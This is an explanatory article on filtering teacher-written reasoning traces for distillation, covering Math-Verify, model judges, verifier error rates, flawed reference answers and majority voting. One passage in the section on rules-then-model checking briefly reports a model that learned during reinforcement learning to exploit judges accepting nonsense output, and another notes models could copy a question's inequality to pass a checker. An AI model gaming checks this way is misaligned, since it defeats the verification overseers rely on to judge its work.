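# Verifying Teacher-Generated Reasoning Data Before Supervised Fine-Tuning

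## What reasoning distillation is and why its data are checked

Reasoning distillation is a method of training one language model on worked solutions that another model has written. The model that writes the solutions is the teacher, usually the larger and more capable of the two. The model that trains on them is the student. For each problem in a collection, the teacher produces a reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought: the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Developers then put the student through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a further round of training in which a model learns to predict given example texts token by token. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.)

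Reasoning distillation is attractive because small models are cheap to run but, without this kind of help, bad at problems with several steps. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022) used a 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 as the teacher and trained much smaller models on its solutions, so nobody had to write solutions by hand. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, a student with 6.7 billion parameters scored 5% when only prompted to reason step by step and 33% after fine-tuning on the teacher's traces. The teacher scored 79%.

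Teacher models make mistakes, and nobody can read several hundred thousand traces to find them. So developers usually run a verifier, which is any procedure that accepts or rejects a trace, and discard the traces it rejects. For mathematics, the verifier is often a program that compares the final answer with a stored one. For code, it runs tests. For open-ended questions, another model may score the trace.

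### What SFT does with a mistake

Write q for the problem and y₁, …, y_T for the tokens of the teacher's trace and answer. The standard training objective, as Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, set it out, comes for a single example to

L(θ) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the student's parameters, and P is the probability the student assigns to the next token, given the problem and the trace so far. Training lowers L by raising the probability of every token in the trace, and L has no term for whether a token is correct. If a trace multiplies 7 by 8, gets 54, and corrects the error two lines later, SFT makes the student more likely to write both the error and the correction.

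The gradient makes this plainer. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, give it for a single position as

∂ℓₜ/∂zᵥ = pᵥ − 1[v = yₜ]

where zᵥ is the raw score the student gives to candidate token v, pᵥ is the resulting probability, and the bracket equals 1 for the token that actually appears in the trace and 0 for all others. The training step pushes the score of the token in the trace up by an amount proportional to 1 − p and pushes every other score down. If the student already gives 56 a probability of 0.95, a correct trace moves it very little (0.05). If it gives 54 a probability of 0.01, the erroneous trace moves it a great deal (0.99). So an error the student would not have made on its own produces a larger update than a correct step it already expects.

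Some researchers change the training objective. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure for traces that contain a wrong first answer followed by a critique and a revision. The procedure keeps the wrong answer as context but excludes its tokens from the loss. Ruan and colleagues train only on tokens they call critical. To find them, they take solutions that reach the right answer, replace each token with likely alternatives, and let the model finish the solution. A token is critical if every replacement leads to a wrong answer. These tokens made up less than 12% of the total, and training on them gave Qwen2.5-7B an average of 59.2% on eleven mathematics benchmarks, against 52.8% for ordinary SFT. The solutions came from the model being trained and not from a separate teacher, but the result is still evidence against the assumption that a right answer makes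 the whole text worth copying.

Ordinary SFT has no such mask. Whatever selection a developer wants has to happen before training.

### The pipeline

The usual procedure starts with problems that are each stored with a reference answer, which is assumed to be correct. The teacher attempts each problem several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens so that the attempts differ. Developers prompt it to put the final answer in a fixed place, typically inside a box, so that a program can find it. The verifier compares the extracted answer with the reference, and normally rejects a trace with no answer in the expected place, even if the reasoning is sound. Developers then remove near-duplicates from the accepted traces and train the student on the rest. Sampling several traces and keeping only the accepted ones is called rejection sampling.

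Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), an open attempt to reproduce another company's pipeline, is a typical example. Its developers generated at least two traces for each of 400,000 mathematics problems, checked the boxed answers with a rule-based program, and had a language model recheck some of the rejected answers.

Filtering by the final answer predates the current generation of models. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a model that served as its own teacher. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, generated rationales and answers for a set of questions. The researchers kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the resulting model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a model thirty times larger that other researchers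 had fine-tuned to answer directly.

Zelikman and colleagues explicitly assume that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. They also explain that if each attempt gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, failed attempts contribute nothing to the gradient of the expected reward. Fine-tuning on the attempts that pass the filter is therefore a rough form of reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own scored attempts. Problems the model always fails contribute nothing to this training. To get around this, the STaR team showed the model the right answer as a hint, asked for a rationale, and deleted the hint before training. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) later found this practice harmful.

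Ho and colleagues used the same answer filter with a separate teacher. The following year, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) scaled up the sampling and named the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model on the human-written solutions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, then used it to generate 100 attempts at each training problem. They dropped attempts with wrong answers and used a Python script to find and drop those with false calculations. When several attempts used exactly the same list of equations, they kept one.

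The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% in this way, and to 49.3% when the researchers pooled accepted traces from several models. Many of the accepted traces repeated the same equations. On average, 53 of the model's 100 attempts at each problem passed, but they contained only about 5 distinct lists of equations. The 33-billion-parameter model averaged 89 correct attempts per problem but fewer than 3 distinct lists, and training on its own accepted traces did not improve its accuracy (54.6% before, 54.5% after).

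### DeepSeek-R1 and its 800,000 examples

The practice became common after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a set of about 800,000 examples used both as SFT data for R1 itself and to train six smaller students. The set included 395,285 mathematics examples, 211,129 code examples, and about 20,500 in science and logic combined. The remaining 177,812 were general requests such as writing, translation and factual questions.

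The checks differed by type of example. An earlier stage of R1's training had used only problems that a rule could score. Mathematical answers in a fixed format were compared with a reference, and competitive programming solutions were run against test cases. For the 800,000 examples, DeepSeek added reasoning problems that no rule could score and used its general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 to judge the answers. V3 was given the question, the reference answer and the answer to be judged, and had to return "correct" or "incorrect". Under the published prompt, an answer is correct only if both its reasoning and its conclusion agree with the reference. This standard is stricter than a rule can apply, but only as reliable as the judge. The published counts are given by domain, not by type of check, so the share judged by V3 is unknown.

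The company sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept only those marked correct. It also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. These filters are for readability, so they can remove traces whose reasoning is sound.

The test cases needed checking too. Competition sites keep theirs private, so for 7,655 programming problems DeepSeek-AI had an older model write programs that generate inputs. The company then discarded any test that a known correct submission failed, and from the rest selected tests that known incorrect submissions failed. The non-reasoning examples went through a different process. Many came from the existing SFT data for V3, some with a chain of thought that V3 added when prompted. Human annotators checked the outputs, since a task such as writing a short poem has no reference answer.

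The students received only SFT, and they did very well for their size. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, the 32-billion-parameter student based on the open model Qwen2.5 solved 72.6% of the problems. The same base model solved 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without distillation. Creating the data took about 5,000 GPU hours, or about $10,000 at rental prices. These comparisons with reinforcement learning are strong evidence for distillation, but they provide little evidence of how much the filter contributed, because none included a student trained on unfiltered traces.

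DeepSeek released the student models but not the reasoning traces used to train them. According to Hugging Face, other groups soon built their own datasets, including OpenThoughts-114k, Bespoke-Stratos-17k and Dolphin-R1. The method has changed little since. *MatVerse* (2026), which presents a materials science model, describes how several strong teacher models, including Claude Opus 4.8 Thinking and Qwen3.7-Max, attempt problems without seeing the reference answer. Its developers keep only the traces whose final answers pass verification.

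### What verifier errors do to the data

A verifier can accept a wrong output, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Recall is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts.

Precision is the figure a developer cares about most, since it describes the data the student will see. But it is not a fixed property of the verifier. It depends on the teacher as well, in the same way that the meaning of a positive medical test depends on how common the disease is. Let a be the teacher's accuracy, r the verifier's recall, and f the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong outputs. Out of N traces, aN are correct and the verifier keeps r of those, which makes a·r·N. The other (1 − a)N are wrong and it keeps f of those, which makes (1 − a)·f·N. The N cancels, and the share of kept traces that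 are correct is

a·r / (a·r + (1 − a)·f)

Two invented cases show the range. In the first, a strict rule-based checker verifies the answers of a fairly good teacher (a = 0.7). The checker almost never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0.01), but its recall is 0.86, the average that *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports for such checkers in mathematics. In the second, the problems are hard for the teacher (a = 0.2) and the verifier is lenient (r = 0.95, f = 0.2).

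| Per 1,000 traces | Good teacher, strict checker | Struggling teacher, lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 200 |
| Correct and kept | 602 | 190 |
| Wrong | 300 | 800 |
| Wrong and kept | 3 | 160 |
| Share of kept traces that are correct | 99.5% | 54% |

The strict checker discards 98 correct traces, 14% of the total correct, and the student trains on almost clean data. The lenient checker has better recall, but nearly half of the training set it produces is wrong. That is still better than the unfiltered data, in which only 20% of the traces were correct.

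In that second case, raising recall to 1 would lift the share only from 54% to 56%. To reach 99% with the same teacher, the developer would have to reduce f from 0.2 to about 0.0024, roughly eighty times lower. When most of what the teacher writes is wrong, the share depends far more on how reliably the verifier rejects wrong output than on its recall.

Real collections mix easy and hard problems, and an overall figure can hide the difference between them. Suppose half of the problems are easy for the teacher (a = 0.9) and half are hard (a = 0.1), with r = 0.9 and f = 0.05 for both. About 95% of the kept traces are then correct, but only two thirds of the kept traces for hard problems are. The filter also reduces the share of hard problems from half of the collection to 14%. This change in the mix of problems is called a selection effect, and it happens even when every verdict is right.

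Developers make extra attempts at hard problems to keep the filter from removing them from the dataset, but this also makes it more likely that a wrong trace gets through. Suppose the teacher cannot solve a problem and makes 16 attempts, and the verifier accepts wrong outputs at a rate of 0.05. If the verifier's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one wrong trace is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%.

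All of this depends on the reference answer being correct. If it is wrong, an accurate comparison rejects every trace that reaches the correct answer and keeps only those that reach the same wrong answer.

### A right answer, valid reasoning, a useful lesson

If the verifier makes no errors, every passing trace has the right answer. But a right answer does not guarantee that the reasoning is valid, meaning that its steps are true and follow from one another, or that the trace teaches well, meaning that a student trained on it improves.

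Ho and colleagues read the teacher's traces that had passed the answer filter on a multiple-choice task about dates and found that 28% contained incorrect reasoning. In multiple choice, faulty reasoning can reach the right option by chance. If "correct" in the formula above is taken to mean "validly reasoned", f is the probability that this happens. For a blind guess among five options, f is 0.2, as high as in the lenient case.

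Stricter filtering gave mixed results. When Ho and colleagues removed the badly reasoned traces by hand, the students did 5–11% worse than those trained on every trace with a right answer. The hand-picked set was smaller, and when the researchers cut the other set to the same size, students trained on the hand-picked traces did 5–8% better. Each well-reasoned trace helped more, but not enough to make up for the lost quantity. This was one small task with models from 2022, so the exact trade-off should not be taken too seriously.

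More recent work suggests that the problem can carry over into the student. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports an audit of distillation for medical questions in which the student's answers became more accurate but its reasoning steps became less accurate. The rate of factual errors rose by 15.6 to 20.4 percentage points in most kinds of reasoning step. For instance, a trace may rule out a wrong option for a false reason and still reach the right answer. Conversely, *Shape of Thought* (2025) points out that a trace with a wrong final answer may consist largely of correct, reusable steps, all of which an answer filter discards.

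The clearest evidence on teaching comes from *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026). They gave the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems to two teachers, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and kept only traces with verified answers. They then trained four base models on each set of traces. All four did better with the gpt-oss traces. Averaged over five benchmarks, the difference was about 5 points for three of the models and 21 points for Llama3.1-8B (50.5% against 29.5%). Neither longer training nor longer outputs at test time closed the gap.

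The students nonetheless fitted the R1 traces more closely, with a training loss of 0.2–0.3 against about 0.6, so a low loss doesn't show that the training data are good either. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to style. R1 often branches into alternative ideas without following them far, and its students learn to do the same. To test this, they removed the R1 traces that branched most, all of which had correct answers, and students trained on the smaller set scored 3.6 points higher on average.

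Luo and colleagues similarly compared 10,000 traces containing abandoned lines of reasoning with 10,000 that had none. The traces without them generally produced more accurate student models with shorter outputs. Problems that lead to false starts are probably harder, so the two sets may also have differed in difficulty.

The teaching value of a trace also depends on the student. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) treats this value as separate from the trace's verified answer and constructs traces for a particular student. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a way to do this for a student's recurring errors. The teacher receives the student's failed attempt, copies its correct opening word for word, and continues from there to a right answer. A trace tailored this way may be of little use to another student, but a comparison with the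 reference answer would accept it for both.

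## OpenR1-Math: checking mathematical answers against a reference

Checking a final answer against a stored one is harder than it sounds. OpenR1-Math-220k, which the Open R1 project released in February 2025, is a good example to study because Hugging Face published both the filtered and unfiltered traces, and the full prompt for the model that judged doubtful cases.

### From 800,000 traces to 220,000 problems

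The problems came from NuminaMath 1.5, a collection of almost 900,000 problems from competitions, forums and school courses. The developers took 400,000 of them and had DeepSeek-R1 write two solutions to each, occasionally four. Each solution was limited to 16,000 tokens. About three quarters of the problems needed fewer than 8,000, and most of the others needed the full 16,000. A solution that hits the limit has no final answer to check, so problems with long solutions were at a disadvantage even before the program compared answers.

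The program was Math-Verify, which Hugging Face also develops. It accepted at least one trace for 55% of the problems, or about 220,000. It accepted none for the other 180,000, for several reasons. R1 got some problems wrong, reached its length limit on others, and gave some answers in a form the program could not read. Some reference answers in NuminaMath were empty or impossible to check automatically.

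To recover some of these problems, the developers gave a subset of them to a judge model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, after removing incomplete traces and problems with no reference answer. They prompted it to compare only the final answers, ignore differences in format and notation, and return "equivalent", "different" or "ambiguous". This recovered 28,000 problems, but Hugging Face does not report the judge's error rate.

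The published totals don't quite add up. A reader asked why the judge's 28,000 had not brought the total to 248,000, since 55% of 400,000 is already 220,000. One of the developers replied that the judge had run only on the "default" part of the dataset (94,000 problems), not the "extended" part (131,000). This doesn't explain the total, but it does mean that rules alone decided what went into the extended part, which includes cn_k12, a large source of Chinese school problems.

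A 7-billion-parameter student trained on the default part scored 90.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 36.7% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's own student of that size scored 91.6% and 43.3% on the same tests. The filtered data were clearly usable, but here too the comparison included no student trained on unfiltered traces. When several traces for a problem passed, choosing among them with a reward model worked no better than choosing at random.

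### How the program compares two answers

Math-Verify's documentation, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, describes three steps.

The program first searches the text for the answer using a list of patterns, from the most specific answer format to the loosest. If a pattern matches in several places, the program tries the last match first, because models usually state their answer at the end. Developers can give boxed answers priority.

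It then cleans up the answer by removing spacing commands, repairing malformed fractions, and reducing "x = 1" to 1, "10%" to 0.1 and "10 cm" to 10. Next, it uses a grammar to parse the result into an object in SymPy, an open-source algebra library, so that it can recognise that a + b and b + a are the same sum.

The program tries several ways of comparing the two answers. It checks whether the strings match, whether the expressions have the same structure, whether their numerical values agree to a set precision, and whether their difference simplifies to zero. It compares finite sets element by element, intervals by their endpoints, and matrices entry by entry.

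These details can greatly change results. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes an older checker that required a fixed closing sentence, could not read boxed answers, and parsed the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as the number 0. When Hugging Face rescored 3,751 models on 1,324 hard problems with Math-Verify, the average score rose by 4.66 points. The scores of DeepSeek's models, which usually put their answers in boxes, almost tripled.

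Suppose a problem asks where √(x − 4) is defined. The reference answer is "[4;∞)", with the semicolon that many countries use because their decimal sign is a comma. The teacher writes "x ≥ 4" in a box, which describes the same set of numbers.

Math-Verify finds the box and parses its contents as a relation between x and 4. It also has to parse the reference as an interval that starts at 4 and includes it, which requires a parser that accepts the semicolon as a separator. The parser may not accept it. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists semicolons among the reasons rule-based checkers wrongly reject answers. If the parser does accept the semicolon, Math-Verify compares an inequality with an interval and, by default, rejects the answer.

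The developers did this on purpose. If the task is to solve 2x − 8 ≥ 0, a model could copy the inequality from the question, and a checker that solved it before comparing would accept the copy. When the reference is an inequality and the model gives an interval, Math-Verify accepts the match because the model has solved the inequality. An optional setting allows matches in both directions. The strict default makes sense for reinforcement learning, where the model being trained could learn to copy the question. In distillation, the teacher is fixed and can't learn this, so a developer who is only filtering traces would probably do better to turn the setting on.

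Lists of answers are also hard to check because order matters for the coordinates of a point but not for a set of solutions, and "1, 2, 3" could be either. Math-Verify uses the notation of the reference to determine whether order matters. It rejects {3,2,1} if the reference is (1,2,3), but accepts it if the reference is 1,2,3 without brackets. The OpenR1 judge had a looser instruction to ignore the order of "coordinate pairs or solutions". If it applied this to the order within a pair, it would accept (5, 3) for (3, 5).

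Sometimes a model puts each solution in its own box. Math-Verify 0.5.2 added support for several boxes within one formula, but *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports that the library rejected a correct answer that had the word "and" between two boxes.

Units can cause a checker to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. If the program drops the unit and keeps the number, "3 hours" and "180 minutes" become 3 and 180 and don't match, while "10 cm" and "10 m" both become 10 and are treated as equal. Angles are a common case. Huang and colleagues give an example in which a rule-based checker rejected a correct answer of 45° because the reference was π/4.

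Checkers also have bugs. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the Skywork-OR1 family of open reasoning models, compares several checkers. One lost the exponent when it read a boxed a², and another occasionally froze. Math-Verify did better, but the developers had to put the reference answer in a box before parsing it, because parsing it directly could change the expression.

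### How often the rules are wrong

Huang and colleagues measured these errors on four datasets that developers use for reinforcement learning in mathematics. They took 1,000 problems from each, collected two responses per problem from models of different strengths, and asked GPT-4o whether each response matched the reference answer. This produced 8,000 labels. Two people checked 1,000 labels, including some from a fifth dataset in general science, and almost always agreed with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.93). The labels record whether a response matches the reference answer, so they don't establish that the reference is correct.

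The researchers then ran three rule-based checkers on the responses of one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision was above 99% in almost every case, and the lowest in mathematics was 98.8%, for Math-Verify on the Skywork-OR1 problems. Recall varied much more.

| Recall | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (string matching) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
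| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The paper's headline average of 86% matches the VERL row for the four mathematics datasets, as does the often-quoted low of 78% on Skywork-OR1. VERL's checker mostly compares strings. Math-Verify, the program behind OpenR1, averages 93%, but its figures can go out of date because the library keeps changing. According to piwheels' *math-verify* page, version 0.5.2 came out in February 2025 and version 0.9.0 in January 2026.

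Recall also fell as the model producing the answers got stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% for the two long-reasoning models, well below its recall for weaker models. Huang and colleagues suggest that strong models solve complicated problems that weak ones can't, and that the answers to those problems are harder to compare. If so, switching to a stronger teacher lowers the checker's recall, because the checker wrongly rejects some correct answers to the complicated problems that were the reason to switch.

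Outside mathematics, rule-based checkers can reject most correct answers. *General-Reasoner* (2025) applied a checker built on Math-Verify to 50,000 answers, drawn from many subjects, that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. The checker accepted 22.2% of them. Acceptance rates were lowest for lists and free text, and lower in physics and engineering than in economics, where many questions are multiple choice.

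Xu and colleagues studied the same problem by examining responses that a checker had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 generated four responses to each of about 250,000 problems, and a widely used program called Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 of the responses. Two language models then reviewed the rejected responses, and the researchers counted a response as correct only if both models judged it correct. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. A manual review of 200 of these confirmed that 199 were correct. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes the 38% as a share of all responses rather than of the rejected ones.

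The most common cause was ordinary language in one of the answers, such as "any odd number of participants" compared with "odd". The highest rate, over 50%, was in cn_k12. These results come from a different program than Math-Verify, but cn_k12 is one of the sources on which OpenR1 did not run its judge, so the extended part of OpenR1 may well have lost many correct traces.

Sampling a second trace doesn't reliably save a problem from a checker that rejects correct answers, because the checker's errors on the same problem usually aren't independent. If they were, a checker that recognises 90% of correct answers would keep a problem with two correct traces 99% of the time. But when the errors come from how the reference is written, the checker tends to reject every correct trace for that problem. Xu and colleagues found at least one wrongly rejected response for 42% of the problems in their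 rejected set. Problems with awkward answers drop out as a group, so the student trains on a collection that leans towards single-number answers.

### Rules first, then a model

The usual remedy, which OpenR1 used, is to have a language model check only the traces that the rules reject. The model can therefore add traces but not remove any, and it has far fewer to check because the rules already handle most of the easy cases.

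Huang and colleagues tested this arrangement with several models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 performed poorly by itself, with recall between 72% and 78%, because it tended to overthink simple comparisons. Adding it after Math-Verify raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8% on DeepScaleR and from 87.7% to 90.3% on Skywork-OR1. General-verifier, a model of the same size trained for this job, raised recall on Skywork-OR1 to 97.6% while precision stayed at 98%.

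Overall precision overstates the accuracy of the second stage, because most accepted traces come from the rules and are almost always right. On the cases the rules rejected, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model had an average precision of 0.68, so about a third of the traces it accepted were wrong. General-verifier reached 0.90. If OpenR1's judge was equally precise and its errors were spread evenly, roughly 2,800 of its 28,000 recovered problems would have a wrong answer. That is tolerable in a dataset of 220,000, but the errors would be in the unusual answer formats that the judge was meant to recover.

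Better recall led to better models in reinforcement learning. Training with Math-Verify alone gave an average of 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, and adding the small judge gave 57.3%. This 2.3-point gain is not a reliable estimate for SFT, because wrongly rejecting an answer in reinforcement learning discourages the model from giving it, while in distillation it only leaves the trace out of the training data.

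Distillation is also less vulnerable than reinforcement learning to judges that accept nonsense, as many do. When Huang and colleagues submitted answers such as a lone "{" to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it accepted about 30% of them, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4%. One model discovered this kind of weakness on its own during reinforcement learning, and its training collapsed. A fixed teacher cannot learn such tricks, but it does produce broken output by accident, which is a good reason to remove incomplete traces before judging, as OpenR1's developers did.

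Some developers still check answers with rules first and a model second in 2026. *DeepVision-103K* (2026), which presents a dataset of mathematics problems with images, runs Math-Verify and then has GPT-5-mini recheck the answers that Math-Verify rejects, though it does this to score benchmarks rather than to filter training traces. Other developers rely more on models. The OpenThinker-32B developers, for example, preferred a model judge to a parser.

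### Answers that are mathematical objects

Rule-based checking works best when the answer is a number. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, March 2026), from a group led by Meta researchers, covers problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. It shows that small differences in how an answer is written can make a symbolic comparison fail. Math-Verify failed to match −4ni with −4in because the imaginary unit was in a different typeface and the letters were in a different order. It also failed to match two equivalent infinite products, one indexed by n and the other by m, where the reference began with the words "The generating function is".

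To find out which checker to trust, the researchers built a test called Principia VerifyBench. They collected 200 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed. Only Math-Verify had accepted 100 of them, and only o3 had accepted the other 100. Two people labelled each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both agreed. o3 was right on 94.05% of these and Math-Verify on the other 5.95%.

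The test shows that when o3 and Math-Verify disagree about an object of this kind, o3 is nearly always right. The second figure doesn't measure Math-Verify's overall accuracy, because the test includes only disagreements. The two percentages therefore have to add up to 100, and the answers that both checkers judged correctly are left out.

The published precision and recall imply that Math-Verify accepted 93 of the 168 answers and that 88 of those were wrong. So the reputation of rule-based checkers for almost never accepting a wrong answer, which comes from mathematics with short answers, may not hold for complicated ones. The sample contains only disagreements, so it can't show how common such false positives are.

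Several ordinary language models did about as well as o3. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human labels in 95% of cases, and the small Qwen3-4B in 92%. General-verifier, the best judge in Huang's tests, reached 83%.

Aggarwal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning with three of these checkers. On problems with mostly numerical answers, the choice of checker hardly mattered, and final averages over a set of benchmarks ranged from 28.7 to 30.5. On problems with mathematical objects as answers, training with gpt-oss-120b raised the average from 13.3 to 31.8, and Math-Verify raised it to 16.3. General-verifier, a judge that is right 83% of the time on hard cases, lowered it to 9.5, though in this setup the model could adapt to the judge's mistakes. A judge's accuracy on one kind of answer is not a good reason to choose it for another kind.

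A stricter alternative is to treat "these two answers are equivalent" as a theorem and have a computer try to prove it. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) reports a test of this approach on 300 examples, with no false positives and four false negatives. In two of these, the answer-extraction program picked out an intermediate result. In another, the model rounded 7/15 to 0.4667, which is not exactly equal. In the last, the automated prover could not show that x²/3 + y²/4 − 1 = 0 and x²/3 + y²/4 = 1 are the same equation. The method is appealing for training data, where a false positive usually does more harm than a lost trace, but 300 examples can't rule out a false-positive rate of around 1%.

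### Wrong and missing reference answers

So far the reference has been correct, but public datasets also contain wrong answers.

*KisMATH* (2025) drew 1,000 problems at random from the GSM8K test set and examined those on which OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the reference answer. It found 11 wrong reference answers and 9 ambiguous questions, about 2% of the sample. This is a minimum, because the check would miss any wrong reference answer that o3 agreed with. GSM8K is also a favourable case, with simple problems, human-written solutions and years of use.

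NuminaMath is less clean, so developers who use it tend to replace or check its stored answers. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a pipeline that discards them. A 72-billion-parameter mathematics model solves each problem using tools, and a reward model scores the solution. If the score is high enough, the solution's answer becomes the new reference. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes a check that takes less compute. NuminaMath stores a written solution along with each answer, so the developers extracted the answer from the solution text and kept the problem only if it matched the stored answer. This catches copying and extraction errors but not mistakes in the solution itself.

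Some of the problems were broken as well. The Skywork developers had people read a few hundred of the remaining problems, and the readers found questions such as "Which number is greater than 0.7", with no list of numbers. These questions had already passed a difficulty test, which required a model to reach the stored answer in at least one of 16 attempts. The developers suspect that the model had seen similar examples in training or that the answers were easy to guess. A trace that reached the stored answer this way would pass any comparison of answers, and a student trained on it would learn to write confident derivations for questions that don't contain enough information to solve.

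The developers then had two large models each vote 16 times on the quality of every problem. They kept a problem if at least 9 of the 32 votes called it valid. With this lenient threshold, they removed between 1,000 and 2,000 of about 105,000 problems.

### Voting among samples

When a problem has no reference answer, developers often make one by majority vote. The teacher attempts the problem several times, the most common final answer becomes the reference, and the traces that reach it go into the training set.

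Aggarwal and colleagues built a training set this way. They had gpt-oss-120b write about 383,000 problems and answer each one eight times, and they required at least five of the eight answers to agree. Counting the votes was difficult because the same matrix or function can be written in many forms. The model compared the answers in pairs, but its judgments were sometimes inconsistent. For example, it could judge answer 1 equivalent to 2 and 2 equivalent to 3, but not 1 equivalent to 3. A further procedure resolved these conflicts. About 249,000 problems remained at the end.

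Voting works if the teacher's errors scatter and its correct answers coincide. The simplest case, which *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses, has only two possible answers. Let ρ be the chance that a single sample is right, and take an odd number m of independent samples. The majority is wrong when at most (m − 1)/2 of them are right, so

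P(wrong majority) = Σₖ C(m, k) ρᵏ (1 − ρ)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to (m − 1)/2

If ρ is 0.6, a single sample is wrong 40% of the time, a majority of 15 samples about 21% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%. If ρ is 0.4, these error rates are 60%, 79% and 98%. Adding samples makes the vote converge on the answer the teacher gives most often. When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even if it gets less than half of the total.

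*Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) tested this on real problems with Qwen3-4B, using eight attempts at each of 29,434 problems. For 9% of the problems, no answer reached half of the votes. When one did, it was correct 87% of the time. Of the 9,218 problems where agreement was 75% or lower, 28% had no usable majority, and the majority answer gave a correct reference for only 69% of the rest. A developer would most like to keep these problems, since the model is still unsure of them.

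The same numbers imply that even when more than three quarters of the samples agreed, about 7% of the resulting reference answers were wrong, compared with the roughly 1% that *KisMATH* found in GSM8K.

Filtering by majority vote can make a training set worse. Suppose a teacher attempts a problem eight times, misreads the question in the same way five times, and solves it correctly three times. A majority vote keeps the five wrong traces and discards the three correct ones, whereas without a filter the student would train on all eight.

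One safeguard is to require more agreement. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes giving a problem a positive label only if the leading answer has both a large enough share of the votes and a large enough lead over the runner-up. If eight votes split four, three and one, the leading answer would meet a simple threshold of one half, but its lead should be too small to qualify.

This helps only if accuracy rises with agreement, which isn't always the case. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) compares differently trained models on problems unlike the ones they trained on, with 16 samples each. As agreement increased, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 60% to 89% for one model but fell from 53% to 43% for another, whose training had made its output more uniform but not more correct. Before relying on a threshold, a developer would need to test it on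 problems with known answers, using the same teacher.

Choosing more carefully among existing samples also has limits. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took majority votes over 16 responses from three open models on 150 competition questions. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was often missing from all 16, so no method of choosing among them could have found it. Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the outcome. Programs that computed the answer did better, correcting more errors than they introduced at every level of agreement tested. A calculation can also be wrong, but it is less likely than another sample from the same model to repeat a mistake in the model's reasoning.

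### Proofs

A proof problem has no final answer to compare, because the question already contains the statement to be proved and every attempt, valid or not, ends by asserting it. Most pipelines leave such problems out. The Skywork developers excluded them as unverifiable, and Aggarwal and colleagues did the same for their benchmark. Training data from these pipelines therefore gives student models a great deal of calculation and very little proof.

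To include proofs, a developer needs a way to check the argument itself. One option is to have a language model grade it, with or without a reference proof for comparison. This is harder than comparing answers because a single false step can invalidate a proof of several pages. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of writing and grading advanced proofs, counts a false positive whenever a grader accepts a proof in which an expert marked even one error.

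Graders also reject valid proofs. Some do so because a proof leaves out a routine step that any mathematician would skip, others because it uses a different but equivalent convention. In one example from *AdvancedMathBench*, the grader rejected a proof because it built the Borel sets, a standard family of subsets of the real line, from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both give the same family. If a developer filters with a grader like this, the surviving proofs will be long-winded and conventional, and the student will learn to write that way.

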